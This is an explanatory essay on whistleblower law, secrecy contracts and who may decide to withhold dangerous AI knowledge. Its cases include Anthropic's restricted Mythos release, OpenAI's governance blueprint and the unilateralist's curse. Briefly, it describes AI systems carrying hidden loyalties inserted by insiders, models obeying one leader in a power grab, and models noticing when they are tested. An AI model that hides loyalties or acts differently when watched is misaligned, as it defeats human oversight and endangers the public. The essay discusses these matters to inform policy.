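2. Companies would set up a verifiably anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
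3. Staff could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth demand went furthest, but the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go to the public. Under these terms, the researcher would report the failed safeguard to the independent body, which could repeat her test. If the body did nothing, she could publish enough to show that the safeguard fails. The letter did not specify who decides that a process has failed, and she would probably decide that herself. No large AI company appears to have accepted the fourth demand.

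### Dangers that break no law

The researcher's legal position is strongest if her employer has broken the law. Since 2011, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, has barred anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to it, including by threatening to enforce a nondisclosure agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements did the same and also required staff to get the company's consent before speaking to federal authorities. No public enforcement action appears to have followed. The rule would protect the researcher if the company had told investors that the safeguard worked,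 but probably not if it had told them nothing about it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It also bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and from retaliating against employees who do. These protections apply when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter.

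SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who trains models and notices the same failure might not. The danger must also be very large. An attack that made 40 people seriously ill would fall below the threshold unless it caused more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the researcher's concern might not qualify if she fears a criminal who directs the model at each step. She would have a better claim if the company had made false statements about its catastrophic risks, because the law forbids that.

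No general American law forbids a company from releasing a model that can attack water plants. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw the break-in and told a government body. They add that most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

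Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law, and voids contract terms that prevent such reports. A Google DeepMind researcher in London therefore has a right that a colleague in California may lack.

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to infringements of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who reasonably believe that their information is true, and it lets them go straight to a regulator. They may go to the press if the regulator fails to act within three months, or six in some cases. They may go to the press immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to a regulator would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success. An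 employer can't override these rights by contract.

The directive covers breaches of law, not every danger. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with serious risks, so releasing such a model with a safeguard the company knows is broken could be a breach. The directive probably does little for someone employed in San Francisco, and it doesn't override national rules on classified information.

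### The bill in Congress

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill counts as an "AI violation" either breaking federal law or failing to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second category would cover the researcher's report even if the release were legal. The bill also protects reports of weak security that might let someone steal an advanced model.

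Under the bill, current and former employees and contractors could report to managers, regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general or any member of Congress. The bill doesn't mention the press. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could ask for a jury trial if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. She could win compensation, her job back and twice her lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The remedies are better suited to someone who is fired than to someone who resigns in order to speak. The bill doesn't mention equity, though a judge could order any other appropriate remedy.

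Twenty-two groups wrote in support of Grassley's bill to the chairman of the committee considering it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. Negotiators had not settled the defence bill by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither measure passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

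Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its Democratic author has been rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. If Congress replaced SB 53 without enacting its own whistleblower protections, the researcher might have fewer rights than she has now. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the company's own draft federal bill would leave whistleblower law to the states.

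### Reporting from a classified programme

If the researcher works for the NSA, she can take her concern to a manager, an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress. She can share the classified part only with people authorized to hear it. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most civil servants, excludes the intelligence agencies, so she depends on separate statutes for protection.

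The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence employees a formal way to report an "urgent concern" to Congress, which includes a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in a classified intelligence activity. The employee first reports it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects or distorts the complaint, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow the agency head's instructions for doing so securely.

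The definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Her complaint could fail on this ground, because officials may say that keeping a flaw for espionage instead of repairing it is a policy choice. Her complaint would be stronger if she could show that the agency broke its own procedure for making that choice or misled the committees about it.

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers advised him that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The congressional intelligence committees received it on 25 September, about six weeks after the officer filed it and only after the dispute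 had become public. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

The 1998 Act gave whistleblowers a way to report but did not protect them from retaliation. Congress added some protection in 2014 and extended it to contractors in 2018. Agencies may not punish staff for reporting, through approved channels, a violation of law, gross waste, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An NSA researcher who warns an inspector general about a danger that breaks no law may therefore have clearer protection on paper than a company researcher who warns a federal agency. But that protection is hard to enforce, because she generally has to appeal within the government and cannot take her case to a jury.

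Some civil servants can even go to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that his agency planned to stop guarding certain overnight flights, although officials had just warned of possible hijackings. He told a reporter, members of Congress protested, and the agency dropped the plan but later dismissed him. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled that the Whistleblower Protection Act could cover him, because only a regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. The information was sensitive but unclassified, and the Act does not protect employees who give classified information to reporters.

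### Thomas Egan's clearance

The Navy denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State, because of his criminal record and past drinking. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. Egan, who was not a whistleblower, appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' complaints about dismissal.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but could not judge whether Egan deserved a clearance. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one involves predicting a person's future behaviour, which it thought security officials could do better than an outside board. Three justices dissented. The Court left Congress free to provide for outside review. The 2014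 protections against retaliation over clearances provide some, but they don't let an employee sue over the merits of the decision.

*Egan* matters to whistleblowers because an agency can punish them by taking away their clearances. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Board couldn't hear a claim that an agency had suspended a clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing, because the Board would have to examine the agency's reasons. An NSA researcher who loses her clearance also loses her job, and she may be shut out of AI company work that involves classified tests.

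### Prison and the public interest

If the researcher gives a reporter the classified report, prosecutors can charge her under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison for each offence. A separate statute with the same maximum covers codes and the interception of communications. The government must prove that she wilfully disclosed defence information, but not that she meant to harm the country. Judges have generally refused to let defendants argue that the public benefited from the disclosure.

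Reality Winner's case resembles the researcher's. In 2017, while working for an NSA contractor, she sent a news site a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. The warning was clearly useful to the people running those systems. She pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years and three months in prison.

The official routes don't always protect employees either. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped a Pentagon inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance programme and spoke to congressional staff before he contacted a newspaper. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and avoided prison, but he had already lost his career.

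Canada, for example, allows a public-interest defence for some officials who reveal secret operational information. The court considers whether the official reasonably believed that the information showed an offence, whether she tried other routes first, and whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. The usual objection to such a defence is that prosecutors might have to expose more secrets to rebut it. Judges could hear some of that evidence in private, but the public would then learn less about why the official was convicted or acquitted.

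### Does a heavier penalty need a stronger justification?

| Penalty | Who imposes it | What the researcher can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Civil damages | A court, if the company proves that she broke an enforceable promise | Whether the promise binds her, including on grounds of public policy |
| Lost equity | The company, if its share agreements permit this | The company's reading of those agreements, if she can afford to sue or arbitrate |
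| Lost clearance | The agency | Mainly the procedure, or retaliation before an official panel |
| Prison | A court, after prosecutors prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Whether she committed the offence, but generally not whether the public benefited |

Prison takes more from people than losing money does, and it marks them as condemned by the whole community. A state therefore needs a better reason to imprison someone than a company needs to withhold a bonus. A heavy penalty also deters more people who would have been right to speak. If the researcher is 70% sure that the plants are in danger, she might risk a year's salary on that judgement but not ten years in prison.

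Greater danger explains the heavier penalty for publishing the working attack on water plants, but the Espionage Act sets the same maximum sentence for publishing a classified report because it exposes official negligence. A judge can distinguish the two cases at sentencing, after the conviction. A stronger justification for the penalty would depend on the particular secret, which no jury considers without a public-interest defence.

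How the penalties rank in severity also depends on the person. Daniel Kokotajlo's equity in OpenAI was most of his family's wealth, and some people would prefer Drake's probation to losing that much. The company could have acted against him without proving anything to a judge. Revoking a clearance has heavy consequences and is subject to weak review, so it is hard to defend when an agency uses it against someone who has just made a complaint.

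### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers chose sensible phrasing for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately".

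Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic before any of his equity in the company vested. He had worked there for four months, and vesting required six. He still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its rivals, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would later have to cut corners.

He therefore had no secret misconduct to reveal. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the word "whistleblower" because he thought he was saying publicly what AI researchers discuss privately. Neither the SEC's rule nor SB 53 would have helped him much. He alleged no securities fraud, he spoke to the public instead of a regulator, and SB 53 probably doesn't cover a pretraining researcher. He needed freedom from a non-disparagement clause, and both companies had backed away from those in 2024.

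Coxon could state his opinion, describe the mood among unnamed colleagues and mention things widely known, such as that models can detect when someone is testing them. An ordinary nondisclosure agreement would have stopped him from publishing test results, internal messages or plans. Readers had to decide whether to believe him without seeing any of these. Some of his critics called the resignation part of a plot to bring in rules that would favour the biggest companies. Others questioned his interests. Coxon replied "I like money, bro" when the political scientist Robert Reich pressed him at a Stanford event in November on why he had kept his OpenAI shares (NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*).

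Coxon got unusual support from inside the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Both men had something to lose by saying so, which makes their statements decent evidence that many insiders share the fear. The statements are weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because these people work together and read the same things.

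A general warning of this kind can succeed without documents because it concerns the whole industry and other insiders can endorse it. The researcher with the failed safeguard has a harder task. If she resigns and writes that one of her employer's models is dangerous, the company can say that it tested the model thoroughly, and the test that proves her right stays confidential. She could report publicly that the safeguard failed in 30 of 100 trials without explaining how to defeat it, but her contract would normally forbid her from disclosing either the failure rate or the method.

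A departing NSA researcher could probably also say that AI frightens her. If she were subject to prepublication review, a reviewer might remove the sentence about water plants. She could go to prison for disclosing the classified result, while her counterpart at the company would usually face a lawsuit.

In the same conversation at Stanford, Coxon said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research. Hirschman's account of exit and voice suggests a reason for his doubt. Resigning won him a large audience, but he can no longer see what the company is doing.

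### When disclosure is justified

In "The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing" (2015), the philosopher Candice Delmas compares people who leak classified information to vigilantes. The leaker overrides a decision about secrecy that a democracy has given to its officials, much as a vigilante does a job that the public has given to the police. Delmas thinks leaking can still be justified if it exposes something the public ought to know and debate, and if the leaker acts with suitable restraint, for example by giving a reporter the three pages that matter instead of the whole archive.

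Eric Boot takes a similar position in *The Ethics of Whistleblowing* (2019). He argues that officials have a duty not to disclose classified information and that one employee shouldn't replace a democratic decision with her own, so publishing such information is wrong unless weightier reasons justify it. The disclosure must serve the public interest, typically by exposing serious wrongdoing. The official should normally try internal routes first and must minimize the harm. Boot also argues that courts could apply a public-interest defence along these lines.

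In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2019), Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue that reporting a colleague who misuses the power of their office is part of the job, rather than a heroic last resort. This is because office holders are given power for particular purposes and, on their view, owe one another an account of how they use it. The organisation, in turn, has to provide a safe way to report. Their argument supports a duty to report internally more directly than it supports going to the press.

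These accounts treat the two versions of the researcher differently. At the company, a manager rather than a public body decided to keep the failed safeguard secret, so the comparison with vigilantes mostly doesn't apply to the researcher. She would break a promise by reporting it, but a serious danger can outweigh a promise even if nobody has done anything wrong. Delmas and Boot would ask more of her at the NSA, at least if the agency followed public rules and the committees knew what it was doing. For Boot, disagreeing with the agency's preference for espionage would hardly be enough to justify disclosure, but lies by officials to the committees would be. Delmas's test might be easier to meet, since the public arguably ought to debate whether the government may leave its own water plants exposed.

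Ceva and Bocchiola's argument applies most clearly to the NSA. The researcher there uses power that citizens have given the agency, so she has a strong duty to report misuse of that power internally, even if she has less freedom to publish. At the company, she uses power that its owners have given her for their own purposes. She may owe her colleagues a report that the safeguard has failed, but it is harder to show that her office alone gives her a duty to the families who drink the water. The ordinary obligation to warn people of a serious danger is a more natural basis for that duty.

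The business ethicist Richard De George thought that an employee has a duty to go public, rather than just permission, only if she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and good reason to think that publicity will prevent the harm. A nondisclosure agreement or a classification marking forbids her to publish that evidence. On his view, secrecy can therefore relieve her of the duty to warn, because she is harder to believe without the evidence.

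### Employees who misjudge the danger

Employees sometimes misjudge what they have seen. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and published transcripts of his conversations with it. Most experts who commented thought he had mistaken fluent text for evidence of a mind. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. He was sincere, had close access to the system and had raised the matter internally first, so he met several of the conditions that philosophers set for justified whistleblowing. His mistake did little damage because the transcripts contained no dangerous information.

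A researcher who publishes a warning about an attack on water plants could do harm by mistake, because she may have read one report and missed another. Perhaps the company has already told the plants' operators, and they need three more weeks to install a repair. Or perhaps the NSA is watching a foreign group that uses the same attack and would change its methods if it heard the warning. She can't know this, because the company and the NSA both limit what each employee sees. If she publishes too early, nobody can take the information back. The risk of such a mistake grows with the number of people who know the secret, since only one of them has to misjudge it.

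Disclosure may also make employers more secretive. A company that expects leaks will show dangerous results to fewer people, so fewer staff will be able to notice a mistake. Outside firms may stop reporting flaws to an agency that can't keep them secret. A permissive rule would also protect people with bad motives, such as an employee with a grudge or one a rival has already hired. On this argument, even a researcher who is right about the plants should accept a rule against publishing, because others who feel just as sure will be wrong.

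This is a strong argument against letting each employee publish the recipe, and a fairly strong one against publishing evidence before anyone has checked it. It gives little reason to stop an employee from telling a regulator, an inspector general or a cleared member of a committee's staff. If she is wrong, they lose a few days finding that out, and they can ask the people who hold the rest of the evidence. Her limited view is a reason to consult these officials, but it doesn't show that her managers, who want the release to go ahead, will judge better than she does.

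The argument also works only if whoever receives her report can understand it and will act. Few regulators have staff who could repeat a test on an unreleased model, and the NSA's inspector general may know more about intelligence law than about neural networks. An official who agrees with her may lack the power to stop a release. The EU's rule partly addresses this by letting her go public if the authorities haven't acted within a fixed time, or at once if the danger is imminent. A three-month wait is reasonable for a badly kept safety record, but she might have only days if the company plans to release the model that week.

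## Who may decide for everyone else that AI knowledge is too dangerous to share?

A fair secrecy agreement may resolve the researcher's own complaint but not the complaints of outsiders, because two parties can waive only their own claims. A boxer who steps into the ring gives up his own claim not to be punched, but not the referee's. Likewise, however freely a researcher signs away her freedom to speak, she and her employer can't waive whatever claims a family near a water treatment plant has against them.

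Judges reached a similar conclusion about dangerous products. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker owed a duty of care to a driver whose wheel had collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer and so had no contract with the maker. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court let bystanders recover damages too. It reasoned that they needed protection more than buyers did because they had no chance to inspect the car.

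The third-party argument shows only that a contract can't cancel outsiders' claims. It doesn't show what those claims are, or that outsiders have any.

### What outsiders can claim

A company might reply that nobody owes the public instructions for an attack. The family near the plant has no more right to a method of attacking it than to the combination of the plant's safe. Publishing the method would also endanger them, so if they have any claim, it is to the company's silence. This seems correct, except that the firm that wrote the plant's control software needs the technical details to make the repair, and the company can send them privately.

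The reply doesn't cover the warning. Someone who digs a pit beside a footpath has to fence it or put up a sign, whereas a passer-by who notices the pit has at most a weaker duty to mention it. A company that trains a model able to attack water plants and then sells access to it is like the person who dug the pit. It owes a warning to the people who might be harmed unless it adds a safeguard that works or withdraws the model. A company that merely discovers a flaw in somebody else's software is closer to the passer-by, although giving a warning is usually so small a burden that staying silent is hard to excuse.

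A state can have a duty to warn its citizens about a danger it didn't create, because protecting them is one of the main reasons for having a state. It may even owe foreigners a warning. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield, whoever had laid it, and was responsible because it had warned nobody. The case concerned shipping, and no court has applied it to knowledge about AI, but the judges based the duty partly on elementary considerations of humanity, which aren't limited to shipping.

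Outsiders plausibly have a claim to a warning when the danger is serious. But someone still has to judge whether a particular warning would help attackers more than it helps everyone else, and most of the people affected can't see the evidence.

### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

A company is usually the first to know about a dangerous result. Its staff ran the tests, so they can tell whether the result reflects a real skill or a badly designed test, and they can restrict the model the same afternoon. An agency would need days or weeks to understand the result, and each person it briefed might leak it.

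By keeping research secret, a company can protect both the public and its own lead over competitors. If it hides a cheap training method, neither criminals nor rival firms can use it, and the managers who decide to hide it may not know which of the two mattered more to them. Outsiders can't infer the motive from the secrecy alone, but they can look for conduct that would make little sense if the company cared only about its lead, such as announcing the danger, giving up sales, helping others repair their systems, or saying when the restriction will end.

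Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good case because the company explained itself at length. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model that it had decided against general release because of a large increase in capabilities. The company was worried about hacking, and according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it described the model as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. It gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members would use the model to find and repair such flaws. It also published the 244-page report, its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

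Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's plan for ending the restriction. The company wanted customers to be able to use models of this class eventually, but it first needed safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would test the safeguards on a less dangerous model. Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, thought the risks were credible and that giving the partners extra time to address them was a reasonable trade-off.

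Anthropic's approach looks better than plain silence. It withheld the model itself but published a long warning, gave up general sales for a time, and said what would have to change before it released such a model.

The decision also had commercial advantages for Anthropic. Claude Fast's user guide, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists partner prices of $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million that it writes, five times the price of Anthropic's model one tier below. Amazon, whose cloud business belongs to the consortium, is a major investor in Anthropic. Declaring a model too powerful to sell is also effective advertising, and competitors find it harder to imitate a model if they can't train their own on its answers. A company with worse motives could therefore have made the same announcement, though none of this shows that Anthropic was insincere.

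Later events fit the stated reasons for the restriction. By September, according to mythos.one's guide *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic was selling a successor called Fable 5.1 to anyone, with safeguards that block high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or pass them to a weaker model. Vetted organisations could get the same model with looser safeguards under the name Mythos 5.1. The release is better evidence that the restriction was temporary than it is of motive, for which it is fairly weak evidence because a company protecting its lead would also have wanted to sell eventually.

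The third-party argument applies even if Anthropic's motives were entirely good. Claude Fast counts 12 founding organisations and roughly 40 vetted operators of critical infrastructure with access. A small water utility or a hospital in Nairobi could read the warning in April but could not use the model to look for flaws in its own systems, and it had nobody to appeal to. Anthropic may have chosen its partners sensibly, since software from a few large firms runs on computers everywhere. But Anthropic still decided whom to protect first, and no law assigned that decision to anyone else.

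### OpenAI's blueprint

Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards for advanced AI, and that no single laboratory, company or special interest group should decide the pace of development. It reasoned that governments have legitimacy because voters can remove them, and that they have classified intelligence, weapons specialists and secure computers that no company can match.

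The detailed proposals give the government less power than this suggests. The Commerce Department's testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had the staff. It could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If the centre missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the centre's findings and explain its response, but it could redact its own safety framework and reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Outside auditors would check each year that the developer followed the rules, but the blueprint does not give them or the centre the power to overrule a redaction.

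OpenAI could defend this division of labour. A legislature sets speed limits without driving anyone's car, and an agency able to block releases might block them for bad reasons. Publishing the findings would also be better than what a centre does when it has stopped publishing anything. The defence works less well for secrecy, because onlookers can't judge a redaction as easily as they can see a speeding car. If the developer decides what is too dangerous or too valuable to print, it still decides most of the cases under a rule the public has chosen.

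OpenAI also has an interest in which rules Congress adopts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, notes that the blueprint appeared in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, and alongside a bipartisan draft bill. OpenAI wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. Its motives are therefore mixed even though it supports democratic control, but that is no argument against the proposals, several of which would bind OpenAI itself.

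### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the state to do much more than evaluate. Two months after OpenAI dismissed him, he published the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In *IV. The Project* he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would run, in some form, the effort to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. He expected the leading laboratories to merge into the government project more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He called this mainly a forecast, but he also argued for it.

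On authority, he argued that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that democracies don't let chief executives command such weapons. Courts, elections and an army that refuses illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries. The special governance structures of AI companies, he wrote, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also thought commercial competition would push companies to race through the most dangerous period, when they might need to give up part of their lead to work on safety.

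Aschenbrenner's argument most relevant to secrecy was that no private company could protect its methods and model weights from the full effort of Chinese intelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later report on how to secure such a project, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories already. If so, there is a strong case for better security but a weaker one for keeping some existing secrets, because findings that Chinese intelligence has already copied are hidden only from the American public and less capable attackers.

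The measures he expected would also change what a researcher can refuse. They include extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a secure room and "reduced freedom to leave". Researchers who joined the project later could read these conditions before accepting them, but those already at a laboratory when it merged would have to accept them or give up the most advanced work. If they accepted, they might lose the option of resigning, and contractual secrecy is easier to defend when researchers can resign.

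Aschenbrenner saw one of the democratic problems. He noted that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, said the country probably shouldn't repeat this, and suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials. Confirmation gives senators a say in who runs the project, but not a way to learn what those officials later decide to hide.

When Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's political forecast in May 2026 for *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of it had not come true. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions in funding, and the government had not taken over. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines extend to 2028 or later. People have continued to plan for a government-run project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, considers a scenario of direct government control and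 proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks.

### People abroad and people at the top

A state answers at best to its own citizens, but a stolen model or a published attack works in every country. Suppose American officials learn of a flaw in software that runs water plants in Ohio and Ghana, and keep it secret for two years so their spies can use it. Voters in Ohio may one day punish them for it, but people in Ghana, who bear the same risk, can't vote in American elections.

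Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States form a coalition with democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, and offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own. This would give more people something in return for the risk. But he modeled the alliance on the secret wartime agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt on atomic weapons, which legislators in both countries couldn't debate because they didn't know about it. Countries outside the coalition, such as Ghana, would be offered benefits on terms that others had set.

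*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, raises the other objection, that secret control of AI might let a few people escape all outside control. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. AI systems that can do their work might make their cooperation unnecessary. A leader could have the systems built to obey him personally. Someone involved in building them could add a hidden loyalty that nobody else detects. Or a small group could have sole access to the best systems for hacking, planning and designing weapons.

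Secrecy makes each of these easier. Independent inspectors can't find a hidden loyalty in a model they aren't allowed to examine, and legislators won't guard against a capability they don't know exists. Davidson and his colleagues therefore recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several parties access to powerful systems.

This challenges the part of Aschenbrenner's argument that relies on old institutions. He counted generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on the state. But he also argued that a chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. If AI can replace engineers, it may also come to replace the soldiers who could refuse illegal orders. The head of a company could misuse an obedient system too, but a single national project would remove the rival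 laboratories that might otherwise notice something wrong.

### Opening the decision to other scientists

Publication lets people who had no part in a discovery find its mistakes and build defences, as cryptographers argued about codes in 2026. It also means nobody has to choose who deserves to know. But attackers read the same papers. As a possible compromise, scientists from many institutions or countries could judge the risk before anyone publishes.

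Influenza researchers faced a similar question in 2011 and 2012, after teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. An American biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals print the results without the methods. In February 2012 a small international meeting convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing in full after a delay. The participants thought that health officials in countries where the virus circulated needed the details to recognise dangerous mutations, and that nobody had a workable system for sending the methods only to the right people. In March the American board reviewed revised papers and changed its advice, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Rotterdam paper. The Dutch government separately required the Rotterdam team to get an export licence before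 publishing.

The wider group had raised the needs of countries with the disease, which Americans might have underrated. But many at the meeting were flu researchers, who had professional reasons to favour publication, so scientists can have mixed motives too. The public mostly learned of the reasoning afterwards.

### The unilateralist's curse

If every scientist who knows a secret decides alone whether to publish it, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a team of well-meaning scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

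Suppose a finding is better left unpublished, and each of the N people who could publish it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication would do good. Each then has a 95% chance of staying silent. If their errors are independent, the chance that all N stay silent is 0.95ᴺ, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95ᴺ.

| People able to publish | Chance that at least one does so by mistake |
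|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Nobody in this example is careless or selfish. A leading AI company could easily have fifty people who know about a training method, and if each of them may publish it on her own judgement, at least one probably will.

Bostrom and colleagues model a group of people who each estimate an action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful by about as much as a typical error, each person has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. If the five took a majority vote instead, the action would go ahead only if at least three made the same mistake, which has about a 3% chance.

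People who can't hold a vote can still require a higher estimate of an action's value before they take it. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If four people could act, each should wait for an estimate as large as a typical error, because her choice changes the outcome only when the others have judged the action less favourably. Under the paper's "principle of conformity", people should become less willing to act alone until the group as a whole is no more likely to act than it should be. That can mean talking to the others, adjusting one's own estimate, or deferring to a vote or an existing law.

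The curse also applies to vetoes. Suppose a warning would do good, but twenty managers, lawyers and officials must each approve it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. By the same calculation, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Letting anyone object will therefore suppress too many warnings, just as letting anyone publish will release too many recipes.

Some historical cases give reason to distrust the principle. Few people with access to the Pentagon Papers seem to have thought Daniel Ellsberg should leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves, and admit that conformity might have done net harm in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, adds examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It argues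 that lawsuits, prison and lost promotions already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule against it would mostly slow progress. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, though it treats well-meaning individuals as a minor part of the problem there.

Both sides could be right about different disclosures. An AI researcher who wants to give a warning already faces strong pressure to stay quiet. A mistaken warning can often be corrected, but nobody can withdraw a working method of attack once it is online. A commenter on the forum post points out that many of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. The reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse depends on everyone judging the common good. Employees whose shares would lose value if the public learned of a danger may all err towards silence, and a majority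 vote among them would then do little to correct the error.

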